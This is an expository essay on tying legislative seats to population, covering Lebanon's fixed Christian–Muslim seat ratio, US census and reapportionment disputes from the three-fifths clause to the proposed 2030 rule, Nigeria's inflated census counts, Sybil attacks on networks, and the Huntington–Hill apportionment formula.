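| Christian seats | 54 | 54 | 64 |
| Muslim and Druze seats | 45 | 54 | 64 |
| Total | 99 | 108 | 128 |

The deputies reached equality by adding nine Muslim seats and keeping every Christian one, which was surely easier for them to accept than abolishing nine of their own. Three years later the government added twenty more, bringing the total to 128. The Peace Accords Matrix, a University of Notre Dame database that tracks how governments carry out peace agreements, quotes el Khazen's account. Ministers first adopted a figure of 134, officially to improve the representation of the Druze and the Greek Catholics. El Khazen thinks the higher figure served to make 128 more acceptable to its opponents.

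The extra twenty seats went equally to Christians and Muslims, so they affected the distribution within each side but not the balance between them. Since the prewar parliament, the Maronites had gone from 30 seats to 34, while the Sunnis had gone from 20 to 27 and the Shia from 19 to 27. The Alawites, a small community with links to Syria, received their first two seats.

Taif therefore replaced one fixed ratio of Christian to Muslim seats with another. Under six to five, Christians had 1.2 times as many seats as Muslims, and under Taif they have the same number. This reduced a Christian's vote weight relative to a Muslim's by a sixth, whatever the two populations were. The agreement had no provision for revising the equal split if the communities kept growing at different rates, so the ratio of vote weights could drift as before.

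Half the seats also gave Christians less power than it appears to, because all the voters in a district choose its deputies, and a large Muslim electorate can decide who holds a Christian seat. Jaulin reports that the political scientist Elizabeth Picard found that the districts drawn for the 1992 and 1996 elections left most Christian deputies dependent on Muslim voters. Christians had half the seats with about 40 percent of the population, but they could not use those seats to block decisions as a group. Picard rejects the "demographic obsession" in writing about Lebanon for this reason.

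### The census nobody holds

Under the Taif formula, a new census would not move any seats, but successive governments have still avoided holding one. Country Studies, a reference series on individual countries, explains that Maronites in particular feared that proof of a Muslim majority would eventually cost them their privileges. A census can still be dangerous to the side that loses by it, because it gives the other side an official number to argue from. India has also frozen its states' shares of seats but kept holding censuses, so the mismatch between seats and population there is public.

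In Lebanon the mismatch has to be estimated, and the best guide is the voter lists. *Christians constitute 19.4 percent of Lebanon's population*, published by L'Orient Today, reports that Christians made up 33.9 percent of the 2022 lists, Sunnis and Shia about 30 percent each, and Druze 5.6 percent. The Monthly's estimate for 2025 is 36 percent Christian and 64 percent Muslim. But voter lists leave out everybody under 21, so they understate the share of communities with more children. They also include people who live abroad. The place of registration can mislead too, because the civil registry usually keeps records in a family's place of origin, as *The Population of Lebanon*, a chapter in an atlas of the country, points out.

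The 19.4 percent in L'Orient Today's title is an estimate of the Christian share of the population that circulated during the presidential crisis of 2023 and met with strong objections. AsiaNews (2023) reported that the question of numbers had returned to public debate and was still unanswered. If Christians are 36 percent of the population, each has on average 1.8 times the vote weight of a Muslim, and 14 percent of the seats would have to move from Christians to Muslims to match the population. If they are 19.4 percent, the ratio is 4.2 and about 31 percent of the seats would have to move. Both seat shares are well above the 6 percent average that Beramendi and colleagues found for lower houses.

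Maktabi told The Nation that everybody already knows Muslims are the majority, and that a census "will not make a revolution". He may be right that confirming the majority would change little, but an official figure for its size could matter more, because it would be much harder to dismiss than an estimate. Muslim leaders might not welcome the result either. The Sunnis and the Shia have 27 seats each, and if a census found one community clearly larger, it would have grounds to claim some of the other's seats.

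A census would also revive the 1932 argument over whether to count emigrants. Zawya's *New data sheds light on population changes in Lebanon* reports a firm's estimate that 1.3 million of the 5.5 million Lebanese nationals lived abroad in 2018. Christian parties spent years campaigning for a law, passed in 2015, that lets descendants of emigrants recover Lebanese nationality, and The Monthly reports that they saw it as a way to restore the balance between the religions. Because the Christian share of seats is fixed at half, new Christian citizens do not add Christian deputies. The campaign makes more sense if its supporters expect to renegotiate the ratio one day and want more Christian citizens when that happens.

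Avoiding a count also causes problems outside parliament. In *Census of Residents* (2021), a Lebanese political party calls for a new census and complains that the state had to plan Covid vaccinations without knowing how many people lived in the country. Yet applicants for citizenship still have to prove descent from a family recorded in the 1932 census, according to The Nation, and voters must return to the district where officials registered their family then, even if they have no other connection with it.

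### The case for sharing power by fixed shares

The main defence of arrangements like Lebanon's comes from the Dutch political scientist Arend Lijphart, who called them consociational democracy in the late 1960s. His argument concerns countries where people vote mostly by community. Under majority rule, the largest community can win every election, and the others have little reason to obey a government they can never join. In a consociational system, the communities' leaders govern in coalition instead. Each community gets a share of seats and public posts, a veto over decisions that threaten it, and control of its own affairs, such as marriage and divorce, which religious courts handle in Lebanon.

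Lijphart's theory asks for shares in proportion to population, so it does not by itself require freezing them. The argument for fixed shares is that they provide the same security the Uplands wanted. Rabih Haber, a Beirut pollster, told The Nation that the country is a reconciliation between Christians and Muslims, and that if seats followed the true numbers, "Lebanon won't be Lebanon anymore". Haber's company says it has counted every Lebanese citizen, but he refused to show the data.

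The record gives the defence some support. Between 1943 and 1975 Lebanon elected nine parliaments and five presidents, and by el Khazen's account its elections became more competitive from 1960. Supporters also mention that the civil war in neighbouring Syria did not set off a similar one in Lebanon. And while shares are fixed, the parties at least don't have to repeat their 1943 fight over emigrants before every election.

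Critics reply that the shares have changed, but never through an ordinary political process. The ratio was settled in 1943 after a threatened boycott and foreign mediation, and changed in 1989 after a long war. In 2008, after armed clashes in Beirut, an agreement reached in Doha, Qatar, gave more power to the Shia districts that Hezbollah represented. The system's most serious weakness is that a group that has outgrown its share can get more only by making the existing arrangement unworkable. Maktabi accepts that the Lebanese have to share power, but says the present system provides "exclusionary stability".

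A related complaint is that the system can barely govern. Practice since Taif requires consensus for major decisions, and Verdeil's *A Dysfunctional Political System* describes the results when consensus failed: the country had no president for months after November 2007 and again from May 2014 to October 2016, and by 2017 parliament had not passed a budget since 2004. But a chamber divided equally between two religions could still pass a budget by simple majority, so most of this deadlock comes from the consensus requirement and from quarrels among Lebanon's neighbours, which Verdeil also blames. The fixed shares cause a narrower problem, which is that a community with a claim to more seats has no way to pursue it.

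### What became of the promise to end it

Each version of the system was supposed to be temporary. Henry de Jouvenel was the French High Commissioner when the constitution of 1926 introduced power-sharing by religion, which he regarded as transitional. Spears's ratio was to last until the next census. At Taif the deputies made abolishing political confessionalism a national goal, to be reached in stages. Parliament would eventually have lost its religious quotas, and fixed shares would have remained only in a new Senate representing the communities.

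The plan had no deadline for its final stage, and the people who had to carry it out held their seats under the quotas. According to the Peace Accords Matrix, parliament kept the quotas for the 1992 election, so the government did not form the Senate. Lebanon still has no Senate, and all 128 seats in parliament are still divided among the communities.

The next election was due in May 2026. On 9 March, with Israel bombing Beirut's southern suburbs and hundreds of thousands of people displaced, parliament voted 76 to 41 to extend its own term by two years. Kayssi (2026), on the Carnegie Endowment's Middle East blog, calls the issue familiar in Lebanese politics. The parliament elected in 1972 sat for twenty years and the one elected in 2009 for nine. Lebanon had been considering an extension before the latest fighting began, according to Reuters's *Lebanon parliament extends its own mandate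 for two years as war intensifies*, so war was again not the only reason. Three parties with mainly Christian support, the Lebanese Forces, the Kataeb and the Free Patriotic Movement, opposed the extension, according to Annahar's *Lebanese parliament approves two-year term extension amid political tensions* (2026). On 7 April the Constitutional Council upheld it unanimously but added that parliament should shorten the delay if conditions allowed, according to International IDEA's *Parliamentary elections postponed by two years until 2028* (2026).

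In October 2026 a parliamentary subcommittee resumed work on the election law. It was considering ten proposals, on matters including the expatriate vote and the shape of the districts, according to Libnanews' *Législatives* (2026). The Senate was also under discussion again. Unnamed politicians quoted in *الانتخابات... تمديد جديد في الأفق؟*, an article on the Lebanese news site Tayyar, suspected that reopening so many disputes at once would provide an excuse to postpone elections again in 2028. Libnanews' *Prolonger le Parlement jusqu'en 2030 ?* (2026) found talk of keeping the present parliament until 2030, but no decision and no agreement among the parties.

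## Who is counted, who votes for them, and how counts are inflated

Lebanon's leaders fought over whether to count emigrants in 1932 because including them changed every community's share. A country that indexes its seats to population can have the same fight at every census, because any group that stands to gain seats has a reason to argue for changing who is counted, or to report people who don't exist.

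### Residents, citizens or voters

One generation after their founding, the Uplands have 6 million people and the Coast has 18 million. Suppose that 4 million of the Coast's people are foreign citizens and that the Coast has more children because it has grown faster. The division of the 100 seats then depends on who is counted.

| Count base | Uplands | Coast | Uplands seats | Coast seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
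| All residents | 6 million | 18 million | 25 | 75 |
| Citizens | 6 million | 14 million | 30 | 70 |
| Adult citizens | 4.2 million | 7.8 million | 35 | 65 |

Ten seats depend on who is counted, even though the population and where people live stay the same. No base makes everyone equal, and the inequality is the same size whether seats are allocated by residents or by eligible voters. The Coast has 2.3 residents for every eligible voter, and the Uplands have 1.4. If seats are allocated by residents, the Coast gets 1.6 times as many seats per eligible voter as the Uplands. If they are allocated by eligible voters, the Uplands get 1.6 times as many seats per resident as the Coast.

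Two Texas voters, Sue Evenwel and Edward Pfenninger, brought the voters' side of this complaint to the US Supreme Court. Texas had drawn its state senate districts to hold roughly equal numbers of residents, and both lived in districts with unusually many eligible voters. The Court's usual measure adds the percentages by which the largest district exceeds the average and the smallest falls short of it. A total under 10 percent normally passes. The Texas map's total was 8.04 percent for residents but more than 40 percent for eligible voters.

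All eight justices upheld the map in *Evenwel v. Abbott* (2016). Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for six of them that representatives serve everybody who lives in a district, because children have a stake in the schools and people who can't vote still need help with a benefits office. The Court held that a state may use total population and declined to decide whether it could use eligible voters instead. The case concerned only districting within a state. For apportionment among the states, the Fourteenth Amendment requires "counting the whole number of persons in each State".

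Congress chose those words in 1866 after a long argument. Thaddeus Stevens, a leader of the Radical Republicans, had proposed dividing House seats by the number of legal voters. James Blaine answered that women, children and others without a vote might have as vital an interest in the laws as voters did. Justice Samuel Alito, who agreed only with the result in *Evenwel*, thought the real goal behind such statements was to keep southern states from gaining too much power. The majority conceded that politics had played a part.

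Allocating seats by number of voters gives states a reason to let more people vote, whereas allocating them by number of residents lets a state bar people from voting and still keep the seats it has because of them. The Fourteenth Amendment's drafters saw this problem and added a penalty that would take seats from a state in proportion to the adult male citizens it denied the vote, but Congress has never enforced it.

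### The dispute over the 2030 census

In September 2026 the government published the Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of the Population of Americans* (2026), a proposed rule that would change who is counted in the next US census. The rule would leave out every noncitizen without a green card, the permit for permanent residence, according to The Census Project's *Mayors, Businesses, Bishops, and Six Former Census Directors* (2026). Green-card holders and children would still count, so the count would not be limited to citizens or to voters. In 2020 the Bureau counted foreign citizens living in the country, whatever their legal status, but not those who were only visiting.

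The legal argument depends on the words "in each State". Since 1790 the government has read them to mean a person's usual residence, and in 1992 the Supreme Court said this can include "some element of allegiance or enduring tie to a place". Roll Call's *Census overhaul proposed by Trump administration could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes the rule's conclusion that "illegal aliens (among others)" lack a sufficient tie.

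That goes well beyond the 1992 case, in which the Court let the Bureau add soldiers and other federal staff stationed abroad, but not subtract anyone who lived in a state. The ACLU (2026), a civil liberties group, argues that the amendment's text forbids the exclusion. Contreras (2025) consulted two law professors on the point in *A big question looming over future redistricting*, and both expect courts to reject the exclusion. Kermis and Shawber (2026) note in *Why the 2030 Census May Not Live Up to the Previous Decennial* that American Indians "not taxed" went uncounted until 1940, but that every census since 1790 has counted resident noncitizens.

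Supporters have a better argument from fairness. Chip Roy, a Texas congressman quoted by Contreras, compared a district of 730,000 citizens and 30,000 unauthorised immigrants with a district of 760,000 citizens. Each citizen in the first has about 4 percent more say. Roy's arithmetic is right, but voters in a district with many children also have more say. Somebody who accepts this effect for children but rejects it for immigrants needs a separate reason why the immigrants have no claim to representation.

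The number of seats at stake is small. Roll Call cites a 2020 Pew Research Center estimate that California, Florida and Texas might each have lost a seat if unauthorised immigrants were left out, to the benefit of Alabama, Minnesota and Ohio. It also cites a 2025 study that found a roughly neutral effect on control of the House since 1980. Neither estimate covers legal temporary residents, whom the new rule would also exclude. Political Wire's *Trump’s Census Proposal Could Cut Seats From Red States* (2026) reports that a New York Times analysis that did cover them found that Texas, a Republican state, could lose a seat it would otherwise have gained.

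The public filed nearly 150,000 comments before the 2 November deadline, and The Census Project reports that most opposed the rule. Forty-five House Republicans wrote in support, and 153 Democrats wrote in opposition. Missouri had sued to have unauthorised immigrants excluded, but dropped its case in September because the proposal offered what it wanted (Schneider, 2026, *Missouri drops lawsuit after Trump administration unveils proposal to cut unauthorized immigrants*). The rule was still not final in mid-November. Marcum (2026), in *The Census Residency Requirements Proposed Regulation is Likely to Be Finalized*, expected the administration to adopt it more or less unchanged, and thought the next president was more likely to reverse it than Congress or the courts were to defeat it. The Supreme Court declined to rule on a similar exclusion during Trump's first term, according to NPR (2026).

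### Counting people who cannot vote

The three-fifths clause of the original U.S. Constitution gave each state seats in proportion to its free population plus three-fifths of "all other Persons", meaning enslaved people. Karlan explains that a full count would have been less fair to enslaved people, because they had no say in choosing the representatives and counting more of them gave more seats to the people who enslaved them. Northern delegates wanted the fraction as low as possible. Many readers mistake the fraction for a statement of what an enslaved person was worth, and wrongly conclude that a full count would have been fairer.

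In the 1790 census, Virginia had 454,983 free people and 292,627 enslaved people. Pennsylvania had 430,636 free people and only 3,737 enslaved people. Congress gave each state one House member for every 33,000 people it counted and dropped the remainders.

| Enslaved people counted | Virginia's seats | Pennsylvania's seats |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 13 | 13 |
| As three-fifths (the actual rule) | 19 | 13 |
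| In full | 22 | 13 |

Virginia had nearly the same number of free people as Pennsylvania but six more seats, and counting enslaved people in full would have widened the gap to nine. As long as enslaved people had neither freedom nor a vote, it would have been better for them not to be counted at all.

The size of the bonus follows from a short formula. Let a state have n people who share political power and m people whom they control, and let each controlled person count as a fraction c. Its seats are then proportional to n + cm, so seats per politically free person rise by a factor of

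1 + c × (m ÷ n).

For Virginia this is 1 + 0.6 × (292,627 ÷ 454,983), or about 1.39. Most free Virginians couldn't vote either, so the bonus went to an even smaller group. The factor grows with every person the controllers add. At the Constitutional Convention in 1787, the Pennsylvania delegate Gouverneur Morris objected that a man who seized people in Africa and sold them into bondage in Georgia or Carolina would end up with more votes than a Pennsylvanian who found the trade horrifying. Counting a group that others control gives the controllers power and a reason to enlarge the group. The same danger would arise if owners of digital minds voted through those minds' copies.

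Abolition made the problem worse for a time. Each freed person counted as one instead of three-fifths, which gave the southern states more seats. By the early twentieth century these states had used poll taxes, literacy tests and violence to stop most of their Black citizens from voting. White southerners then held the extra representation that came from counting Black residents in full, which the founders had refused them.

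American prisoners are a smaller present-day case. The census counts them where they are held, and almost no state lets them vote from prison. This mainly affects districts within a state, because most prisoners are held in their home state but often far from home. Karlan calls them "electoral ballast" in mostly white districts whose residents have very different interests from theirs. She cites a 2004 report that found seven New York state senate districts met the population requirement only because they contained prisons. A senator from one of these districts said he ignored letters from inmates and regarded the prison staff as his real constituents. He also supported the harsh drug laws that added to the prison population.

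Ginsburg's defence of counting everybody assumed that a representative would answer such letters. That assumption is reasonable for children, because their parents vote in the district. It relies on Burke's idea of virtual representation, which failed completely for the enslaved because the voters' interests were opposed to theirs. Guards who vote in a prison's district don't own the inmates, but they may gain from longer sentences.

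Unauthorised immigrants fall between these cases. Their neighbours do not control them, and many are relatives. About 8 percent of Texas households include an unauthorised immigrant, according to Pew figures that Contreras cites. Her sources also point out that citizens in places with many unauthorised immigrants would lose under a citizens-only count, because their representative would have more residents to serve. So the slaveholder comparison fits immigrants poorly in most districts, though it would fit an employer who housed hundreds of temporary workers and dominated the local vote.

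### Nigeria's competitive censuses

People who agree on whom to count can still dispute how many there are. Nigeria became independent in 1960 as a federation of three regions, each with its own dominant party, and allocated seats in its lower house by population. The last colonial count, in 1952–53, had put 55 percent of Nigerians in the North. The North therefore held more than half the seats, and a party that won nearly all its seats could govern the whole country.

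Politicians in the East and West hoped that a census in 1962 would end the North's majority. The first returns showed that the North's population had grown by about a third in ten years, and the East's by more than 70 percent. The British official in charge of the census judged much of the Eastern count false. Northern officials then checked their own figures and said they had missed about 8.5 million people, which restored the North's majority. Prime Minister Abubakar Tafawa Balewa, a northerner, threw out the results and ordered a new census for November 1963.

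This time the federal government ran the count. Enumerators had to see each person, and inspectors from other regions watched them. The first total was still 60.5 million, which officials thought impossibly high, so they settled on 55.7 million.

| | 1952–53 count | 1963 count | Growth | Seats in 1959 | Seats in 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 16.8 million | 29.8 million | 77% | 174 | 167 |
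| East | 7.2 million | 12.4 million | 72% | 73 | 70 |
| West, including Lagos | 6.4 million | 13.5 million | 111% | 65 | 75 |
| Nigeria | 30.4 million | 55.7 million | 83% | 312 | 312 |

Growth of 83 percent in about a decade means nearly 6 percent a year, roughly twice what births and deaths could explain. Some of the increase probably came from counting people whom the colonial census had missed, because Nigerians who expected a count to lead to taxes had avoided it. But an undercount large enough to explain the gap is hard to believe. The Eastern government rejected the results and sued, but the Supreme Court ruled that it had no jurisdiction.

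The regions had lost a great deal of trust by padding their figures, and the North's share of the seats fell only from 56 to 54 percent. They padded them anyway because a region's seats depend on its share of the total count. Suppose that 100 seats are divided between the Uplands, with 6 million people, and the Coast, with 18 million. If the Uplands report 9 million and the Coast reports its true figure, the Uplands get 33 seats instead of 25. If the Coast also inflates its figure by half, the Uplands get 25 again. No region gains when all inflate by the same proportion, but a region that alone stays honest loses seats, so each has a reason to cheat whatever it expects the others to do.

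Nigeria's 1973 census counted nearly 80 million people, and the military government that took over in 1975 annulled it. For the March 2006 census, the National Population Commission tried technical checks, mapping the country with satellite images and using machine-readable forms and fingerprints. It also dropped the questions about religion and ethnicity. The authorities told people to stay at home so that nobody could be counted in two places.

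The result was 140 million people, with 9.4 million in the northern state of Kano and 9.1 million in Lagos, the state that contains the country's largest city. Lagos had run its own parallel count, which gave 17.5 million. Population had a weight of 30 percent in the formula that divided federal revenue among the states, so a higher count brought a state money as well as standing. Lagos therefore had the same motive to exaggerate that it suspected in Kano, and counting locally did not make its figure more reliable. In 2013 a census tribunal annulled the official results for 14 of Lagos's 20 local government areas. That year the commission's chairman said that Nigeria had not had a credible census since 1816, and he resigned soon afterwards.

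The technology could prevent double counting, but Lagos still doubted that the people operating it were neutral. The American founders had tried a check that didn't depend on neutral officials. Their Constitution apportioned both seats and direct taxes by population, so a state that exaggerated its numbers would also owe more tax. James Madison argued in *The Federalist* that these opposing interests would balance each other and keep the count honest. The idea was sound, but Congress levied such taxes only a few times, and without them states had no tax reason to avoid overcounting. In Nigeria, a larger count brought more seats and more money, so both incentives encouraged inflating it.

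### One party with many identities

Computer scientists face the same problem on networks that anybody can join under any name. Many networks protect themselves from faulty or hostile machines by spreading a job over several participants, assuming most will be honest. In a Sybil attack, one party defeats this protection by secretly creating enough identities to outvote the others. John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, described the attack in a 2002 paper, *The Sybil Attack*, named after a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities.

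Douceur's main result is that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such attacks are always possible except under assumptions he calls extreme and unrealistic. His argument starts from the fact that a machine that receives only messages from strangers cannot directly identify who is behind a name. It can only set each name a task that uses up something scarce, such as a puzzle that takes a certain amount of computing to solve in time.

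But the task has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant, so an attacker with ρ times that participant's resources can pass as ρ participants, rounded down to a whole number. Somebody with fifty times the computing power gets fifty identities. The tests must also take place simultaneously. Otherwise the attacker can use the same hardware to pass under one name after another, and the number of false identities has no limit.

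Letting existing members vouch for new ones doesn't help much. If a newcomer needs five sponsors, an attacker who already has five false identities in the network can use them to sponsor any number of others. Without an authority, a network could keep attackers out only if all participants had nearly equal resources and the whole network tested everyone at once. Douceur thought neither condition was realistic in a large system.

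A census of human beings comes closer to meeting these conditions than a computer network does. Each person, rich or poor, has exactly one body, which can be in only one place at a time. Nigeria's stay-at-home order in 2006 worked as a simultaneous test, and an enumerator who insists on seeing each person is checking a resource that everyone has in the same amount. The Nigerian figures went wrong because the enumerators and their superiors could record people they had never seen. Douceur's result does not remove this risk, because his remedy is an authority that participants can trust, and an authority that sells or invents identities does not protect a network.

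People are naturally limited to one body each, but digital minds would not be. A group of them could copy themselves in time for a census, and every copy might pass any test that the original could. The authority would then have a harder job than in Douceur's case, where the false identities were only names and exposing them harmed nobody. A careful inspector would find no fraud if each copy were a separate mind with its own interests.

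## What sets an adjustment in motion: the US Congress after the 1920 census

Even an accurate census has no effect on seats until someone acts on it. The US Constitution requires a count every ten years and requires seats in the House of Representatives to follow population, but it sets no deadline for reallocating them. Before 1929, each reapportionment required an ordinary act of Congress, so members whose seats were at risk could vote on whether it happened. Congress passed such an act after each of the first thirteen censuses. After the fourteenth, in 1920, it passed none for the rest of the decade, and the House kept the seats allocated from the 1910 count.

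### Why the House stopped growing

Congress used to avoid most of the conflict by adding seats. Each decade it chose the size of the House as well as the formula, and it reduced the size only once, after the 1840 census. No state lost a seat after the censuses of 1890, 1900 and 1910 (Kromkowski and Kromkowski, 1991, *Why 435?*). The House grew from 325 members to 433 over those three reapportionments, and reached 435 when Arizona and New Mexico became states. Virginia kept ten seats throughout, although its share of the House fell from 3.1 to 2.3 percent.

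The House has to grow more to keep every state from losing seats when states grow at very different rates. If a state's share of the population falls by a tenth, the House has to grow by about a ninth for that state to keep its seats, so the state that has fallen furthest behind determines how large the House must be. After the 1920 census, the House would have needed 483 members, 48 more than it had. Members had already given up their individual desks for tighter seating, according to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center's *The House Limits its Number*. Representative Theodore Burton of Ohio warned that a larger House would be "a genuine mob" (quoted in Steingart 2023, *Statecraft by Algorithms*). Leaders also didn't want to pay for more offices and clerks, according to KPBS's *Stuck At 435 Representatives?*.

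In January 1921 the House voted 276 to 83 to stay at 435 seats. At that size, a state could gain a seat only if another state lost one. Twelve seats would have moved, and eleven states would have lost at least one: Indiana, Iowa, Kansas, Kentucky, Louisiana, Maine, Mississippi, Missouri, Nebraska, Rhode Island and Vermont. Together they had 90 of the 435 representatives and 22 of the 96 senators, about a fifth of each chamber. That was too few to win a vote, but the Senate's loose limits on debate meant they could delay one there. The bill died in the Senate when the session ended in March, and Campaigns & Elections' *Reapportionment Then and Now* attributes this to obstruction by senators from the losing states. In October the House considered a compromise of 460 seats and sent it back to committee by 172 votes to 168. The House did nothing more about reapportionment until 1926.

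Supporters of reapportionment tried to use the Constitution to force a vote. By long precedent, a bill on the census or on apportionment could jump ahead of other House business, on the theory that the Constitution had ordered it. Speaker Frederick Gillett called this unreasonable in a May 1921 ruling, which appears in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Cannon's Precedents, Volume 6*. He agreed that Congress had to apportion seats after a census, but saw "no reason why it should be done to-day instead of to-morrow". In April 1926, supporters of a 435-seat bill claimed this privilege to get the bill out of committee, and the House rejected the claim by 270 votes to 92. Because the duty had no deadline, Congress could postpone it indefinitely.

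### What the members argued about, and how they voted

The 1920 census was the first to find most Americans living in urban places, although it counted any town of more than 2,500 people as urban. Opponents of reapportionment attacked the count, arguing that the war had drawn young men from farms into factories and that many would soon go home. A representative from Missouri, which stood to lose seats, called the census "viciously inaccurate, unreliable and unfair". The complaint about timing was reasonable in 1921, but the expected return to the farms did not happen, and by 1930 the urban share of the population had risen to 56 percent.

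Many of the new city dwellers were immigrants. Edward Little of Kansas objected to letting "semicivilized foreign colonies in Boston, New York, Chicago" dominate the country's councils, and rural and southern members proposed leaving noncitizens out of the count. George Tinkham of Massachusetts wanted to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment's unused penalty for denying men the vote, which he estimated would have taken 28 seats from eleven southern states. Congress rejected both ideas. Prohibition, the national ban on alcohol that began in 1920, made the distribution of seats matter even more, because rural districts generally supported it and cities generally didn't.

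These arguments take up much of the record, but they may not have decided many votes. Napolio and Jenkins (2023), in *Conflict over Congressional Reapportionment*, studied eight roll calls between 1921 and 1929. They used regression to estimate the effect of each of five factors on a member's vote while holding the others constant: the member's party, distance from the party's ideological centre, whether the state would lose seats, which party controlled the state's legislature, and how densely populated the member's district was.

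Losing seats had by far the most consistent effect. On five of the votes, all about a House of 435, members from the eleven states due to lose a seat were 64 to 70 percentage points less likely to support the bill than members from states due to gain one. But they were also 68 points less likely than members from gaining states to vote to send back the 460-seat compromise, which would have taken seats from fewer states, so they did not oppose every form of reapportionment. Republicans were generally more supportive than Democrats. Population density made no measurable difference once the other factors were held constant.

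Across all eight votes, Napolio and Jenkins estimate the effect of losing seats at 38 points and the effect of being a Republican at 7. Both figures are probably too low, because Napolio and Jenkins count a May 1928 vote to send a 435-seat bill back to committee as a vote for reapportionment. The bill's opponents therefore appear as its supporters on that roll call.

Hostility to cities may still have influenced votes, despite the finding on density. Most of the losing states were rural, so a prejudice shared across a state would appear in the regression as an effect of losing seats. But the people who gave speeches against cities often came from states that stood to lose seats. Ira Hersey, who called the power of large cities one of the greatest dangers to the republic, represented Maine, which was about to lose one of its four seats.

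Bouk (2021), in *House Arrest*, blames the deadlock on the decision to cap the House at 435. That fits the voting evidence well, because the cap meant that some states would lose seats. Napolio and Jenkins suspect that most members wanted some reapportionment but that no single version had more support than doing nothing. Leaders who wanted to save money and space opposed a larger House, while members from the eleven states that would lose seats opposed a House of 435. Whichever bill came up, its opponents could join with members who were content to keep the old seats.

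Meanwhile, district populations grew more unequal. Late in the decade, according to Campaigns & Elections, the population of one Michigan district had reached 1.35 million, and that of a district in California 1.25 million. Missouri was divided into sixteen districts, and ten of them had populations below 180,000. The Michigan district had at least seven times as many people as any of those ten. Congress's failure to act explains only part of that gap. By the 1930 census, California had about 515,000 people for each of its eleven seats and Missouri had about 227,000 for each of its sixteen, a ratio of 2.3. The rest of the gap came from how each state had drawn its districts.

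Reapportioning the House after the 1920 census could have changed laws. About 15 percent of the House's recorded votes during the decade had margins smaller than the number of seats that should have moved, though nobody can tell which of those votes would have gone the other way.

### The 1929 Act

Congress ended the deadlock by giving up on reapportionment from the 1920 census and writing a rule for later censuses. The main sponsors of the resulting act were Edward Hart Fenn, who chaired the House census committee, and Senator Arthur Vandenberg of Michigan. The act became law on 18 June 1929.

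1. The number of seats stays at whatever it already is, which in 1929 was 435.
2. After each census, in the first week of a specified session, the president sends Congress every state's population and the number of seats it would receive.
3. Congress may pass an apportionment of its own, with a different formula or a different number of seats.
4. If that Congress passes nothing, the president's figures take effect, using the formula from the last apportionment.
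5. The Clerk of the House certifies the new numbers, which apply from the next congressional election.

Under the 1929 Act, the new shares took effect if Congress did nothing, whereas previously the old ones had stayed in place. Vandenberg told a Senate committee that the bill took nothing from Congress "except its right of anti-Constitution inertia". States with a fifth of the votes could still block later bills, but to save their seats they now had to pass one, which required a majority in both chambers.

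It also helped that members voted before the 1930 census. Karlan compares their position to a modest veil of ignorance, in which people choose a rule without knowing who will gain from it. Members nevertheless had a good idea of the likely outcome. According to TIME's *National Affairs*, people already expected California to gain six seats and Michigan four, and a Mississippi senator whose state expected to lose tried to filibuster the bill. But expected losses are easier to accept than certain ones, and the forecasts were inaccurate, with California gaining nine seats rather than six.

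President Hoover sent the first statement in December 1930. Congress passed no apportionment of its own, so the Clerk issued the certificates on 4 March 1931. The change took 27 seats from 21 states. Ten years earlier, Congress had been unable to pass a change that would have taken 12 seats from 11 states.

The trigger still depended on officials outside Congress. Under the 1929 text, the default took effect only if the president's statement arrived on time, so a president could have stopped the process by withholding it. The Act also gave much more influence over the result to whoever decides whom to count, because seats can follow from the count without a vote. This is one reason the rule proposed for the 2030 census has drawn so much opposition.

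### Who gets the last seat

An apportionment formula has to turn fractional shares into whole seats. In 1910, Massachusetts's population entitled it to 16.006 seats and Texas's to 18.526. The method Congress had adopted by 1850 gave every state the whole number in its share, then assigned the leftover seats in order of the largest fractions. Statisticians discovered that a state could lose a seat under this method because the House had grown. After the 1880 census, Alabama would have had eight seats in a House of 299 but only seven in a House of 300.

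Two professors proposed replacements and argued over them through the 1920s, before congressional committees and in *Science*. Walter Willcox of Cornell defended the method of major fractions, which rounds a state's share up once it passes the halfway point between two whole numbers. Edward Huntington of Harvard defended the method of equal proportions, which compares states two at a time and gives a seat to whichever state's gain would leave the smaller relative difference between them in people per seat.

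Huntington's principle leads to a short formula. Suppose that one state has population p and a seats, another has population q and b seats, and one more seat is available. If the first state gets it, the second has more people per seat, by a ratio of

(q ÷ b) ÷ (p ÷ (a + 1)).

If the second state gets it, the ratio runs the other way and is

(p ÷ a) ÷ (q ÷ (b + 1)).

The seat should go to the first state if the first ratio is smaller. Rearranging that condition gives

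p ÷ √(a(a + 1)) > q ÷ √(b(b + 1)).

Each side depends on one state only, so nobody has to compare every pair. The method, which has been law since 1941, gives each state one seat and then gives every further seat to the state with the highest value of

p ÷ √(n(n + 1)),

where n is the number of seats the state already has.

In this example, three states with 7,200, 2,000 and 800 people share ten seats. Each state gets one seat first, which leaves seven. The table shows each state's priority for its next seat, and an extra column shows what happens if the smallest state later grows to 3,200 people.

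| Seats already held | State of 7,200 | State of 2,000 | State of 800 | Same state with 3,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,091 | 1,414 | 566 | 2,263 |
| 2 | 2,939 | 816 | 327 | 1,306 |
| 3 | 2,078 | 577 | 231 | 924 |
| 4 | 1,610 | 447 | 179 | 716 |
| 5 | 1,315 | 365 | 146 | 584 |
| 6 | 1,111 | 309 | 123 | 494 |

With the original populations, the seven highest numbers are 5,091, 2,939, 2,078, 1,610, 1,414, 1,315 and 1,111. Six belong to the largest state and one to the middle one, so the states get 7, 2 and 1 seats. After the smallest state grows, its 2,263 replaces the 1,111, and the states get 6, 2 and 2 seats. The largest state loses a seat even though it has lost no residents. The growing state, with four times its original population, doubles its seats to two and narrowly misses a third, with a priority of 1,306 against 1,315. Twenty more residents would have secured the third seat.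 Real margins can be just as thin relative to the population. New York lost a seat after the 2020 census by 89 people.

Major fractions uses the same kind of list but divides by 1.5, 2.5, 3.5 and so on. Huntington's divisors are slightly smaller, beginning with 1.41 and 2.45, and the difference shrinks as states get larger, so his method favours small states slightly more. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences endorsed Huntington's method in 1929 because, of five known methods, it fell in the middle between those that favoured large states and those that favoured small ones. Steingart points out that this support is weaker than it sounds, because Congress was seriously considering only two of the five.

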